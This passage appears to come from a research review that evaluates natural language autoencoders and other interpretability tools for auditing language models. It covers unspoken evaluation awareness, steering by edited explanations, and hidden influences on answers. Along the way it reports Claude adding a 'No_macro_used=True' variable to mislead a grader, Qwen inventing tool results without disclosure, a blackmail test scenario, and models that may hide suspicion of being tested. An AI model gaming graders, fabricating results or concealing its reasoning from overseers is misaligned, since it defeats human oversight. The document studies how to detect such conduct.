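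Bazzani and Mossing later ran a similar test on 4,913 problems from the MATH benchmark, with a single grade. A judge saw the problem, Qwen3-8B's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether the NLA's text contained a plausible account of how the model had solved the problem. The NLA produced five texts per problem, and only one had to pass. This test is convenient for comparing NLAs, but an invented method would also pass if it were plausible. A verbalizer that recognized a quadratic equation could write "using Vieta's formula" regardless of how Qwen3-8B had reached its answer.

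### Why reconstruction could not settle it

Reconstruction could in principle show that a verbalizer did not invent an intermediate step. If the reconstructor used a text to rebuild the activation more accurately than is possible without knowing that step, the text would have to convey the step somehow. Hu and Greenblatt looked for such evidence but found that the NLAs were too inaccurate to provide it.

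An NLA with a good FVE on ordinary text can still fail here, because activations just before the answers to similar problems differ much less from one another. Suppose that activations from ordinary text have an average squared distance of 1 from their mean, and that the NLA's average squared error is 0.3. Its FVE is 0.7. If the activations before math answers have an average squared distance of only 0.2 from their own mean, the same error gives

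FVE = 1 − 0.3 / 0.2 = −0.5

and we would do better by ignoring the text and always guessing the mean.

On the math problems, guessing the average direction beat Qwen's NLA. Hu and Greenblatt then varied only the price in a problem about how many cans of soup someone can buy for a dollar. On these variants, guessing the average direction beat all three NLAs. Gemma's NLA still responded to the price, while Qwen's apparently did not.

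Text can carry information even when its FVE is negative. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers corrected an error shared by all of Qwen's reconstructions, and more than three quarters of the reconstructions were then more accurate than the average activation. The NLA could distinguish between problems, but it was largely insensitive to the numbers in them, which a chain of calculations depends on.

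They also scored invented explanations the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote these from the problem statements and ten examples of NLA text, without access to any activation. A single invented explanation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was as good. The real text therefore carries more information than a typical guess, but not enough to show that its steps came from the target.

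### Editing an explanation to steer the model

Even if 14/7 is in Gemma's activation, Gemma may not use it. It may have memorized that an octagon has 20 diagonals and recalled the formula without applying it. Researchers can test this by changing the explanation and checking whether Gemma's output changes to match.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in the rhyming experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. Their steering vector is the difference between two outputs of the reconstructor, AR:

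Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They add it to the target's activation h at the same token and layer, scaled by a chosen strength α:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The first line of the couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". In the NLA's text for the line break, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At a strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings. But only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

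They also tried replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier research had located the rhyme planning. The weak result on Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer.

The edited text contained both "mouse" and "house", so the vector may have made those words more likely whether or not Claude was planning a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their second experiment avoids it. A system prompt gave Claude a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd one.

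The researchers edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. They averaged the vectors from five explanations and added the result at one token of the system prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and did so more than when a random vector was added. Every answer was still a number. The edit doesn't name any number that Claude should give, so it can't work just by promoting a word. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief Claude holds before it chooses.

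Šekrst and Geld's objection, that the vector may act like an extra instruction in the prompt, still applies. The behavior also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Claude.

### Vectors from other problems

Hu and Greenblatt ran the same kind of test on one of the two mistakes their graders had accepted. The problem was to find the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's text mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When they edited the text to be about powers of two with composite neighbors and steered Gemma with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

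The NLA may not have read this mistake from Gemma's activations, because Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed it from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Correcting the mistake may not be what fixed the answer either, because 17% of the vectors the researchers took from similar edits to other problems also changed Gemma's answer to the right one.

They then ran the comparison on 65 wrong answers where an edit seemed likely to help:

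| Vector added to Gemma's activation | Answers corrected |
|---|---|
| From an edit to the explanation of the same problem | 11 of 65 |
| From an edit to the explanation of another problem, chosen at random | 10 of 65 |

The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they don't seem to share a component that represents "mistake". Hu and Greenblatt think that disturbing the activation is often enough to push Gemma to the right answer, which would be plausible if the right answer was already a close second. With 65 cases, the test could have missed a real ten-percentage-point advantage for the matching vector, but it doesn't support the idea that the edits worked by correcting the mistakes they described.

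Without the second row, the 11 corrected answers would have looked like modest evidence for the NLA's explanations. A random vector might not have exposed the problem, because a change in an arbitrary direction may affect a model much less than the kind of difference an edit produces. The reward experiment's only control was a random vector, so a vector from an unrelated edit might also have raised the share of odd numbers.

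### Opposite edits

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used a better comparison, in which two edits to the same explanation should have opposite effects. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, which writes out its reasoning and often interrupts that reasoning with "Wait", and collected explanations at the ends of paragraphs. The last part of each explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that part with a prediction that the model would either continue the solution or start to doubt it, then added the resulting vector once.

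The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt, at 200 points of each kind.

| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| From the edit that predicts continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction its words describe, while a random vector of the same length had little effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. Vitenko used a low strength of 0.25 because stronger steering suppressed doubt even with the control edits, which would have hidden the effect of the wording.

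The edit that predicts doubt contains the sentence "Wait, let me double-check that," so it may promote the word "Wait" much as the rhyme edit may promote "mouse". Vitenko also tested longer stretches of reasoning by averaging the doubt edits from 35 points in one solution and adding the average throughout new solutions, but the amount of doubt didn't clearly change.

The verbalizer may have contributed nothing to the steering. Vitenko acknowledges that passing handwritten sentences about checking and continuing through the reconstructor alone might produce a similar vector. The NLA's FVE was only 0.30 on reasoning, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text, and one explanation from a rerun quoted a sentence the model had never written. Editing such explanations still steered the model, so successful steering doesn't show that the rest of an explanation is true.

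An edit test therefore needs several comparisons, each of which addresses a different rival explanation:

| Comparison vector | What it would mean if this worked as well as the real edit |
|---|---|
| Random, same length | Any disturbance of this size changes the output. |
| From an edit to another problem's explanation | The effect doesn't depend on what this explanation says. |
| From the opposite edit | The effect doesn't follow the meaning of the edit. |
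| From the same edit to text written without the activation | The verbalizer's reading of the activation wasn't needed. |

If an edit beats all four, the researcher has good evidence that the activation at that token affects the output, and that the verbalizer's text helped find a direction that matters. This doesn't show that the target was in the described state before the edit, because a vector can create a state that wasn't there. Vitenko's doubt edit, for example, raised doubt at points where the model was about to continue normally.

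The slope problem would allow a stricter test. A researcher could change 14/7 to 21/7 in the NLA's text, leave every mention of the final answer alone, and see whether Gemma answers 3. The edit doesn't name the new answer, so Gemma would have to divide 21 by 7 to reach it. If Gemma answered 3 more often than with the comparison vectors, that would be evidence that it can calculate its answer from a value represented at that token. To show that Gemma calculated its original answer this way, the researcher would also need to remove the representation of 14/7 and find that Gemma could no longer answer 2.

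## Unspoken awareness of being tested

Researchers can check the verbalizer's text about the slope problem because they can work out from the problem itself that 14/7 is a correct step. They have nothing similar to check the text against when it describes a model's suspicion that it is being tested, unless the model mentions that suspicion.

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test. At some tokens, though, the NLA's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that output is accurate, the transcript is weaker evidence of how Claude would treat a real engineer.

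Evaluation awareness is the usual term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is unspoken when the model doesn't mention it in its answer or its written reasoning.

### Predicting which way the measure should move

Although researchers can't observe the belief, they can change things that ought to strengthen or weaken it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three such changes and predicted for each whether the NLA would mention tests more or less often. They measured awareness in a transcript like this:

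1. Choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out its calls to tools.
2. Have the NLA explain the activation at each token.
3. Have a language model grade each explanation for whether it refers to a test or benchmark.
4. Count the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 explanations passes.

A separate grader read the transcript itself for spoken awareness.

The hard part was getting the first grader to ignore explanations that only describe a task's format or subject. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader's judgments of NLA text are close to theirs, but it doesn't test whether the text matches what Claude believes.

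The distinction between recognizing a task's format and being aware of a test also remains unclear. The phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as aware, while a mention of an Indian chemistry exam did not. A model could recognize the layout of a problem from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, without believing that anyone is testing it.

### The three manipulations

The first manipulation compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts from real use. The NLA measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real coding sessions at Anthropic. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% for ordinary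 conversations on Claude.ai.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor, but two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The 16% and 26% are above that range, whereas an evaluation at 6% would fall within it.

In the second manipulation, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 while it worked through six evaluations. They took the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a matched prompt without that statement, then added this vector at every layer. Steering toward testing raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it on all six evaluations, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions), where the model never mentioned being tested.

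However, those layers included the one the NLA reads, so the researchers had put the concept there themselves, as with the pirate vector in the activation oracle test. The result shows only that the NLA can express the concept when it is present.

The comparison was also with unsteered runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a later audit that added control vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving. A vector from a similar pair of prompts about testing, at a much lower strength, changed spoken awareness no more than these controls did. Anthropic also warns that this vector may make the model friendlier and more conversational.

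For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. In one GPQA question, the task is to match data from a chemical analysis to one of four compounds, labeled A to D. The rewritten version begins "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab" and lists the same four candidates in a sentence. After the rewriting, the NLA measure was equal or lower for all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within noise.

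### A relative measure

On the blackmail test, the NLA measure of test awareness was lower than the measure of spoken awareness. This is a clear failure of the NLA measure, because a model that writes that it may be in a test must represent that idea somewhere.

The researchers attribute the failure to sampling, because the responses run to thousands of tokens and only a small part of each mentions the test. If that part took up 50 tokens out of 3,000, for example, 50 random draws would miss it about 43% of the time. But they also found that the NLA's explanations of tokens right next to where Claude states its suspicion didn't indicate awareness, so more sampling in that region would not have helped. When the NLA's explanations elsewhere don't indicate awareness, that is therefore weak evidence that Claude suspects nothing.

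Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations or conditions, but is not calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean that Claude thinks there is a 20% chance of being in a test. The number depends heavily on the rule for combining tokens. Suppose 0.6% of a model's tokens, scattered at random, produce an explanation that passes the grader:

| Rule | Score |
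|---|---|
| Share of tokens graded aware | 0.6% |
| Share of transcripts with at least one aware token in 50 | 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26% |
| Share of transcripts with at least one aware token in 300 | 1 − 0.994³⁰⁰ ≈ 84% |

Real tokens aren't independent, but the example shows why figures based on different rules can't be compared. Anthropic has used several such rules. For Claude Mythos Preview, it read one token at the start of each of the model's turns. It found awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns in its audits and latent awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns in real coding sessions. For Mythos 5, it used the share of 300 sampled tokens that the grader marked as aware.

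The system card for Mythos 5.2 has another measure of this awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects awareness to a particular choice the model made. Saying that the model used its awareness in this way is a stronger claim than saying that it represents being tested. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the measure as unclear and says the card gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

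### Belief, topic or style

The three manipulations show that something in Claude's activations varies with whether Claude is being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that nothing in the design shows it is a belief. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would vary in the same way.

The objection applies most clearly to the realism edits. Rewriting the chemistry question made it seem less likely to come from a test, but also removed the lettered options and made it chattier. A verbalizer that responded only to exam formatting would pass this check. Steering didn't change the prompts, so a state that encodes only their layout wouldn't obviously respond to it, but steering did insert the concept that the NLA then reported.

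Both coding sessions that the measure flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests another rival explanation. The NLA was probably right that the activations concerned evaluation, but they did so because evaluation was the topic of the conversation, not because Claude believed it was being tested.

To separate belief from style, researchers need to vary them independently:

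| Prompt | Prediction if the measure tracks belief | Prediction if it tracks style |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, with signs of a test | High | High |
| Benchmark format, with good evidence of real use | Low | High |
| Ordinary conversation, with good evidence of a test | High | Low |
| Ordinary conversation, with signs of real use | Low | Low |

Comparing benchmarks with ordinary conversations mostly covers the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same result. The two middle rows can distinguish between the explanations. A fifth condition, an ordinary conversation about evaluations, would show whether the verbalizer is reporting the model's belief that it is being tested or only the topic of the conversation.

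Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a design of this kind to test linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from chatbot conversations. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions, without mentioning a test, and a probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites this result to support its own controls for benchmark artifacts.

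When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of format and context, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognized all of the casual "evaluation" prompts, while the usual probe recognized none. But those casual prompts were opening lines of dialogue from a research dataset, which a model would have little reason to take for a test. The new probe may have learned to recognize the datasets, because the labels were based on where each prompt came from, which doesn't show what the model believed about it.

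Some evidence from the Claude audits counts against a simple format explanation. Anthropic built one group of audit transcripts from real coding sessions, either by continuing from the start of a session or by reconstructing it. These transcripts look much more like real use than a benchmark. Anthropic's probes scored them about the same as real sessions, but the NLA measure was markedly higher for them. However, Mythos 5 itself acted as the investigator, and text from an AI investigator may differ in style from what a person would write.

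Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. These conversations resemble alignment tests in subject but come from users. NLA-measured awareness stayed low on them, so the measure doesn't simply respond to dangerous topics.

### Asking the model instead

Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test takes far fewer resources than using an NLA, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the NLA.

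A follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and connect clues it had not connected while answering. The verbalizer gets only one activation, so it is expected to be less able to draw new conclusions.

The first half of this argument is plausible. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The gap between Opus 4.6's two rates could reflect unspoken awareness or suspicion prompted by the question itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its own follow-up question may overestimate awareness for this reason.

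The second half is weaker because a verbalizer doesn't need every clue. One activation often holds the theme of a conversation, which NLAs convey best. In one audit of Mythos Preview, a simulated customer of a credit union asked about adding a beneficiary and hinted at suicide. The model's written reasoning treated the customer as a person who might be in distress, while the verbalizer described the conversation as an AI safety test. The model may have suspected a test, but a verbalizer that recovered only "bank assistant, customer hinting at suicide" could have inferred one on its own, because it started as a Claude model and may have learned what safety tests look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes.

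Their other reason is that a deceptive model might deny knowing that it was in a test, whereas a verbalizer would lose reward if it left out a large part of the activation. This is an advantage over asking the model, but as with a hidden objective, the verbalizer would lose very little reward by leaving out a suspicion that accounts for only a small part of the activation.

Bai's *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compares three methods for detecting test awareness in Qwen2.5-7B, using 200 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model answered multiple-choice questions about whether the interaction was an evaluation, an activation oracle answered the same questions from the model's activations, and a judge checked the NLA's explanations for awareness. The model's own answers showed the highest rate of awareness, while the rates from the oracle and the NLA were below 5%.

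This doesn't show that asking the model is more accurate. Every prompt came from an evaluation, so a model that always answered "likely an evaluation" would have scored 100%. The questions also suggested the idea of an evaluation, while the NLA's text had to mention it without that hint. In a separate test about stories the model was going to write, the NLA's text contained no answer to more than 95% of Bai's questions, so the lack of any mention of evaluation is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. Qwen is also far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6 and may recognize fewer tests.

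The oracle justified one answer by saying that "the structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". But the layer number and the row of placeholder symbols were in the oracle's own prompt, not the target's, so the answer was in effect about whether the oracle was being tested. Released oracles with broader training didn't make this mistake, but the comparison between methods was still inconsistent, with the oracle reporting more awareness than the model for Qwen3-8B and less for Gemma-2-9B.

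Anthropic made a larger comparison of three measures on the Mythos 5 audits: the NLA, probes and a follow-up question that asked for a probability. All three generally distinguished audits from real use. They also gave higher scores to scenarios that another Claude model had rated as suspicious, such as one where a purchasing assistant has to obtain weapons-grade nuclear material. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another across the audit transcripts.

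That limits how accurate they can be. If two measures each had a correlation of 0.9 with the model's belief, their correlation with each other would have to be at least

0.9 × 0.9 − √(1 − 0.9²) × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

So at most one of the three measures can track a single belief that closely within the audits. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some or all of them may be noisy or biased. Either way, the measures disagree about individual transcripts even though they all passed the same checks of direction, so passing those checks doesn't show that a measure is accurate for a particular transcript.

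### A model with a known answer

To score a method on individual prompts, researchers need to know whether the model recognized each one as a test. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism whose output shows this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, X100, that print § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on reasoning from which a language model had removed any discussion of evaluations or the symbol. The resulting model rarely mentions any suspicion about a request's purpose, but it still prints the symbol.

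The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, with or without one additional statement.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real chatbot conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

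The MMLU row shows the result of a kind of manipulation that the Claude experiments lacked. The symbol almost disappears when the prompt states that this is not an evaluation, even though the questions keep their format, so the symbol can't be a response to format alone.

The symbol may not depend only on what the model believes, either. The model could be applying the rule it learned to the sentence in the system prompt, whether or not it believes that sentence. Telling it that it is in deployment hardly changes the result for MMLU, perhaps because a deployed model can be evaluated too. Without such a statement in the system prompt, the symbol appears mainly on questions that look like exam questions. It tends to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model remarked that it was answering a test question, but not where Qwen remarked that the request seemed intended as an evaluation.

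Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations at earlier tokens, using tools built on the original Qwen model. The scores below are medians over four sets of prompts, for the best version of each tool at the token just before the model starts to reason.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens, which converts activations into likely words | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
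| Activation oracle | 0.632 |
| The same question to the oracle's base model, without oracle training | 0.362 |

None of these is reliable, and the oracle's score is the best of 18 ways of questioning it, chosen on the same four sets. The untrained model's AUC of 0.362, in the last row, is worse than chance, but reversing every answer would raise it to 0.638, slightly better than the oracle. Its answers therefore held about as much information as the oracle's, which makes the oracle's score less impressive, though a researcher would need known answers to discover that the untrained model's should be reversed.

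In one set, taken from a collection of reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Hard, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A verbalizer could therefore score well on this set through text inversion alone.

Every tool came from the original model, so the scores may be low partly because the tools did not carry over to the retrained model. A probe trained on the symbol itself would show whether the information was available at that position.

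The researchers didn't test an NLA, but their organism would be good for testing one. They could give the organism MMLU questions with and without the statement that this is not an evaluation, and count how often the NLA's text describes the situation as a test. If the NLA tracks what the organism recognizes, the count should fall along with the frequency of the symbol. If it tracks the format of the questions, the count should stay about the same. If it mostly recovers text from the prompt, the count might even rise, because the statement adds the word "evaluation".

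Such a test would still not cover the case that began with Kyle. In similar scenarios where an AI agent has an opportunity to act against its employer, the symbol appeared in only 0.2% of responses, and in 0.4% when the prompt included an explicit statement that this was an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues consider the scenarios too different from the organism's training data, so the symbol does not provide a known answer in these scenarios.

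## Audit questions: hidden knowledge, misleading hints, fabrications and secret objectives

Auditors look for more than awareness of being tested. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's text described this variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

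An auditor would want to know whether the model knew it was breaking the rule, and whether it would have added the variable if it had expected no grader. Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, so Bazzani and Mossing built tests around similar questions whose answers are known, using Qwen3-8B as the target model.

### Knowledge that a model can't report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that help a model predict the next word of a text but that it probably never learned to talk about in chat training. A writer's age is an example, because teenagers and people in their thirties tend to choose different words.

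| Fact to identify | Texts | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a blogger | 901 blog posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 or older |
| Period of a book | 996 prose excerpts | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 |
| Native language of a writer | 849 essays in English | Nine languages |

They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. For each remaining text, the NLA described activations from four to eight random positions. Qwen then answered the question once from the text and once from the NLA's descriptions.

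Qwen did better from the descriptions with almost all of the 32 question phrasings tested, so bad phrasing is an unlikely explanation.

The verbalizer's training could explain the improvement, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions for its warm start by reading texts and listing the features most useful for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer may have learned from these to comment on style. If it recovered some old-fashioned phrases from an activation, the verbalizer itself could identify the period from them, even if the target model had not. Qwen also received between 32 and 64 descriptions of each text, because the NLA described every position eight times.

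A useful baseline would be another copy of Qwen trained to write Sonnet's descriptions from the text without activations. If Qwen answered just as well from this copy's descriptions, the improvement would come from putting the style into words, and the test would not show that the target had recognized the period.

The test is also less informative for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 can report the three facts if asked, so an NLA for Opus could score well without revealing hidden knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing recommend first asking each new target model about the facts and replacing any it can report. They expect the three facts to work for models roughly as capable as Qwen3-8B.

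### Whether a hint caused the answer

The black-square test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asks for a fact that the transcript settles. Bazzani and Mossing's version asks whether a misleading square changed Qwen's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle:

1. They show Qwen 30 exam questions with a square on the correct option, then one with a square on a wrong option.
2. They collect five answers to the last question, then remove its misleading square and collect five more.
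3. If Qwen chooses the marked option with the square and the correct option without it, they count the answer as influenced. If Qwen gives the same wrong answer both times, they count it as not influenced.
4. They discard questions where fewer than four of the five answers agree.
5. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimates the probability that the hint influenced Qwen.

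The rerun in step 2 supplies the correct answer, and the judge never sees it. Qwen is wrong in both groups, so the judge can't succeed by blaming the hint for every wrong answer, which was the shortcut in Denamganaï's experiment. Bazzani and Mossing also matched the two groups of 438 questions for difficulty, because otherwise the judge could have guessed that Qwen would have failed the hard questions even without the hint.

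The rerun shows that the square changed the answer, but not whether Qwen treated the square as reliable or just continued the pattern from the first 30 questions. A verbalizer's account of the reason would therefore still need a separate check.

The choice of token may partly explain why Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to NLAs did not raise scores on this test. At the square, Qwen has not yet answered and may not have read all of the options. Denamganaï compared nine positions and found that a linear probe detected a hint's effect best just before the model wrote its answer.

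Even there, the NLA's text helped readers little. Denamganaï gave readers two accounts, one in which the hint drove the answer and one in which the model reached the answer on its own. On questions where every hint pointed to a wrong option, no reader of the NLA's text gained more than 8% over swapped evidence. A language model that read the transcript up to the answer gained about 17% for Qwen and 4% for Gemma, perhaps by judging how tempting the hint was.

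Denamganaï also asked which kind of hint the prompt contained, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked grading function. The language model could easily tell from the transcript. Readers of the NLA's text gained at most 2% for Qwen and 5% for Gemma, so the text at this position conveys little, if anything, about the kind of hint.

The probe's success on Qwen may be slightly exaggerated, because Denamganaï chose the position where the probe worked best. But on Gemma, Denamganaï reused that position without searching again, and the probe did even better than on Qwen. The probe also learned from labeled examples, while the readers of the NLA's text had none.

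In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood made a fairer comparison by training a simple classifier on the words in the NLA's text and a probe on the activations. Sood tested two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The main experiments used opinion questions from surveys, so knowing the right answer could not help.

Sood asked each question with and without some form of pressure, such as "A recent survey found that most people chose option (C)". The model counted as swayed if its answer changed to the suggested option. The classifier then had to recover three facts from the NLA's text:

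| Fact to recover | AUC on the survey questions |
|---|---|
| The answer the model gave | At least 0.98 |
| The option that the pressure favored | 0.81 and 0.92, in the two cases where Sood could measure it |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

The text therefore conveys the pressure and the answer but hardly anything about the link between them. A classifier that saw only the model's answer did just as well at detecting a change. The probe did better:

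| Form of pressure | Answer alone | NLA text | Probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a short biography states a preference | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| A survey result | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The gap is large for the survey result but small for the user's preference, so it isn't clear how much the NLA left out in the second case. On another dataset, where users also stated opinions, the classifier detected a change with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92. That dataset has only 32 distinct claims, and Sood suspects that their shared wording made the task easier.

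Sood used a classifier because a language model judge had failed a check. Sood added an unusual word to every text from a swayed answer and to no others, then asked the judge which text in each pair came from the swayed answer. The judge was right 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. A low score can therefore result from a flaw in the judge rather than in the NLA. But the added word was unrelated to influence, so a judge without labeled examples had little reason to connect it with swayed answers. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this problem by giving their judge 48 labeled descriptions.

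To find out why the text leaves out the link, Sood added one of three sentences to it: a true statement about whether the user's opinion had influenced the model, a false one, or an unrelated sentence. Reconstruction was no better with the true statement than with the false one, and it was worse with either than with the unrelated sentence. Sood suggests that NLA training never rewarded a verbalizer for reporting influence. This is plausible, but the added sentences also differ from the descriptions the reconstructor was trained on, so it may have been unable to use them.

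### Other edits to the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues collected prompt edits that concern causes nobody had planted, which are harder to suspect than a hint. They sampled 30 new responses for each edit. An edit counted as effective if it changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points.

Some agents predicted these effects from the transcript alone, while others could also query an activation oracle or an NLA up to five times. The NLA could describe up to 32 positions per query. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B.

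| Agent | Transcript only | With an activation oracle | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

Neither tool improved any agent's score, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. Allowing more consultations or more positions did not help Opus either.

The agents did use the NLA's text, and it sometimes helped. In one case, a user pasted code from a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into readable code. Gemma wrongly described one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The agent first thought the surrounding code had caused the mistake. But the NLA's text at that point mentioned optimization and not decompilers, so the agent instead predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake when it saw the expression alone, and it did.

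In another case, the NLA's text misled the agent. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The NLA's text repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had recalled one. Gemma had copied "xqc" from the default setting of another tool, and changing that setting eliminated the behavior. The agent had identified the correct cause when it read only the transcript.

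The NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones. In at least one case, Opus treated the absence of a cause from the NLA's text as evidence against that cause. The text can't support this inference because the NLA almost never states causes.

These results don't directly test claims about beliefs. In their summary of the research, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. An NLA could be right about this without helping anyone predict the effect of an edit. But they point out that the claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it not viewed doing so as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when they rest on these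 tools.

They also acknowledge that most of their behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. We can't tell from Anthropic's published audits how much the tools add in such cases, because most don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone.

### Made-up results

In Bazzani and Mossing's third test, Qwen attempts office tasks such as finding a citation or checking a status, but a tool it needs is broken, so it can't complete the task honestly. They wrote 62 tasks and kept the ones where Qwen reliably invents the missing information without disclosing this. The NLA then writes 48 descriptions of activations from around the invented value, and a judge rates how clearly each one indicates that the information is fake. One description that counted as indicating this mentioned "mock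 license records".

Only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without a fabrication counted, so the NLA doesn't describe everything as fake. But Bazzani and Mossing had made up the tasks, and the word "mock" could mean that Qwen recognized an artificial situation. The verbalizer could also have recovered the tool's error message and inferred that the value must be fake. Two comparisons would help:

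| Version of the task | What it would mean if the text still described the value as fake |
|---|---|
| The tool works and returns the value that Qwen had invented | The text is responding to the artificial situation. |
| The tool is broken, but the user has already supplied the value | The text is responding to the error message or the artificial situation. |

The transcript also shows that Qwen invented the value, but not whether Qwen represented it as invented. If the NLA's text doesn't mention a fabrication, the NLA may have missed that representation, or there may have been none to report. A perfect verbalizer could therefore score less than 100%.

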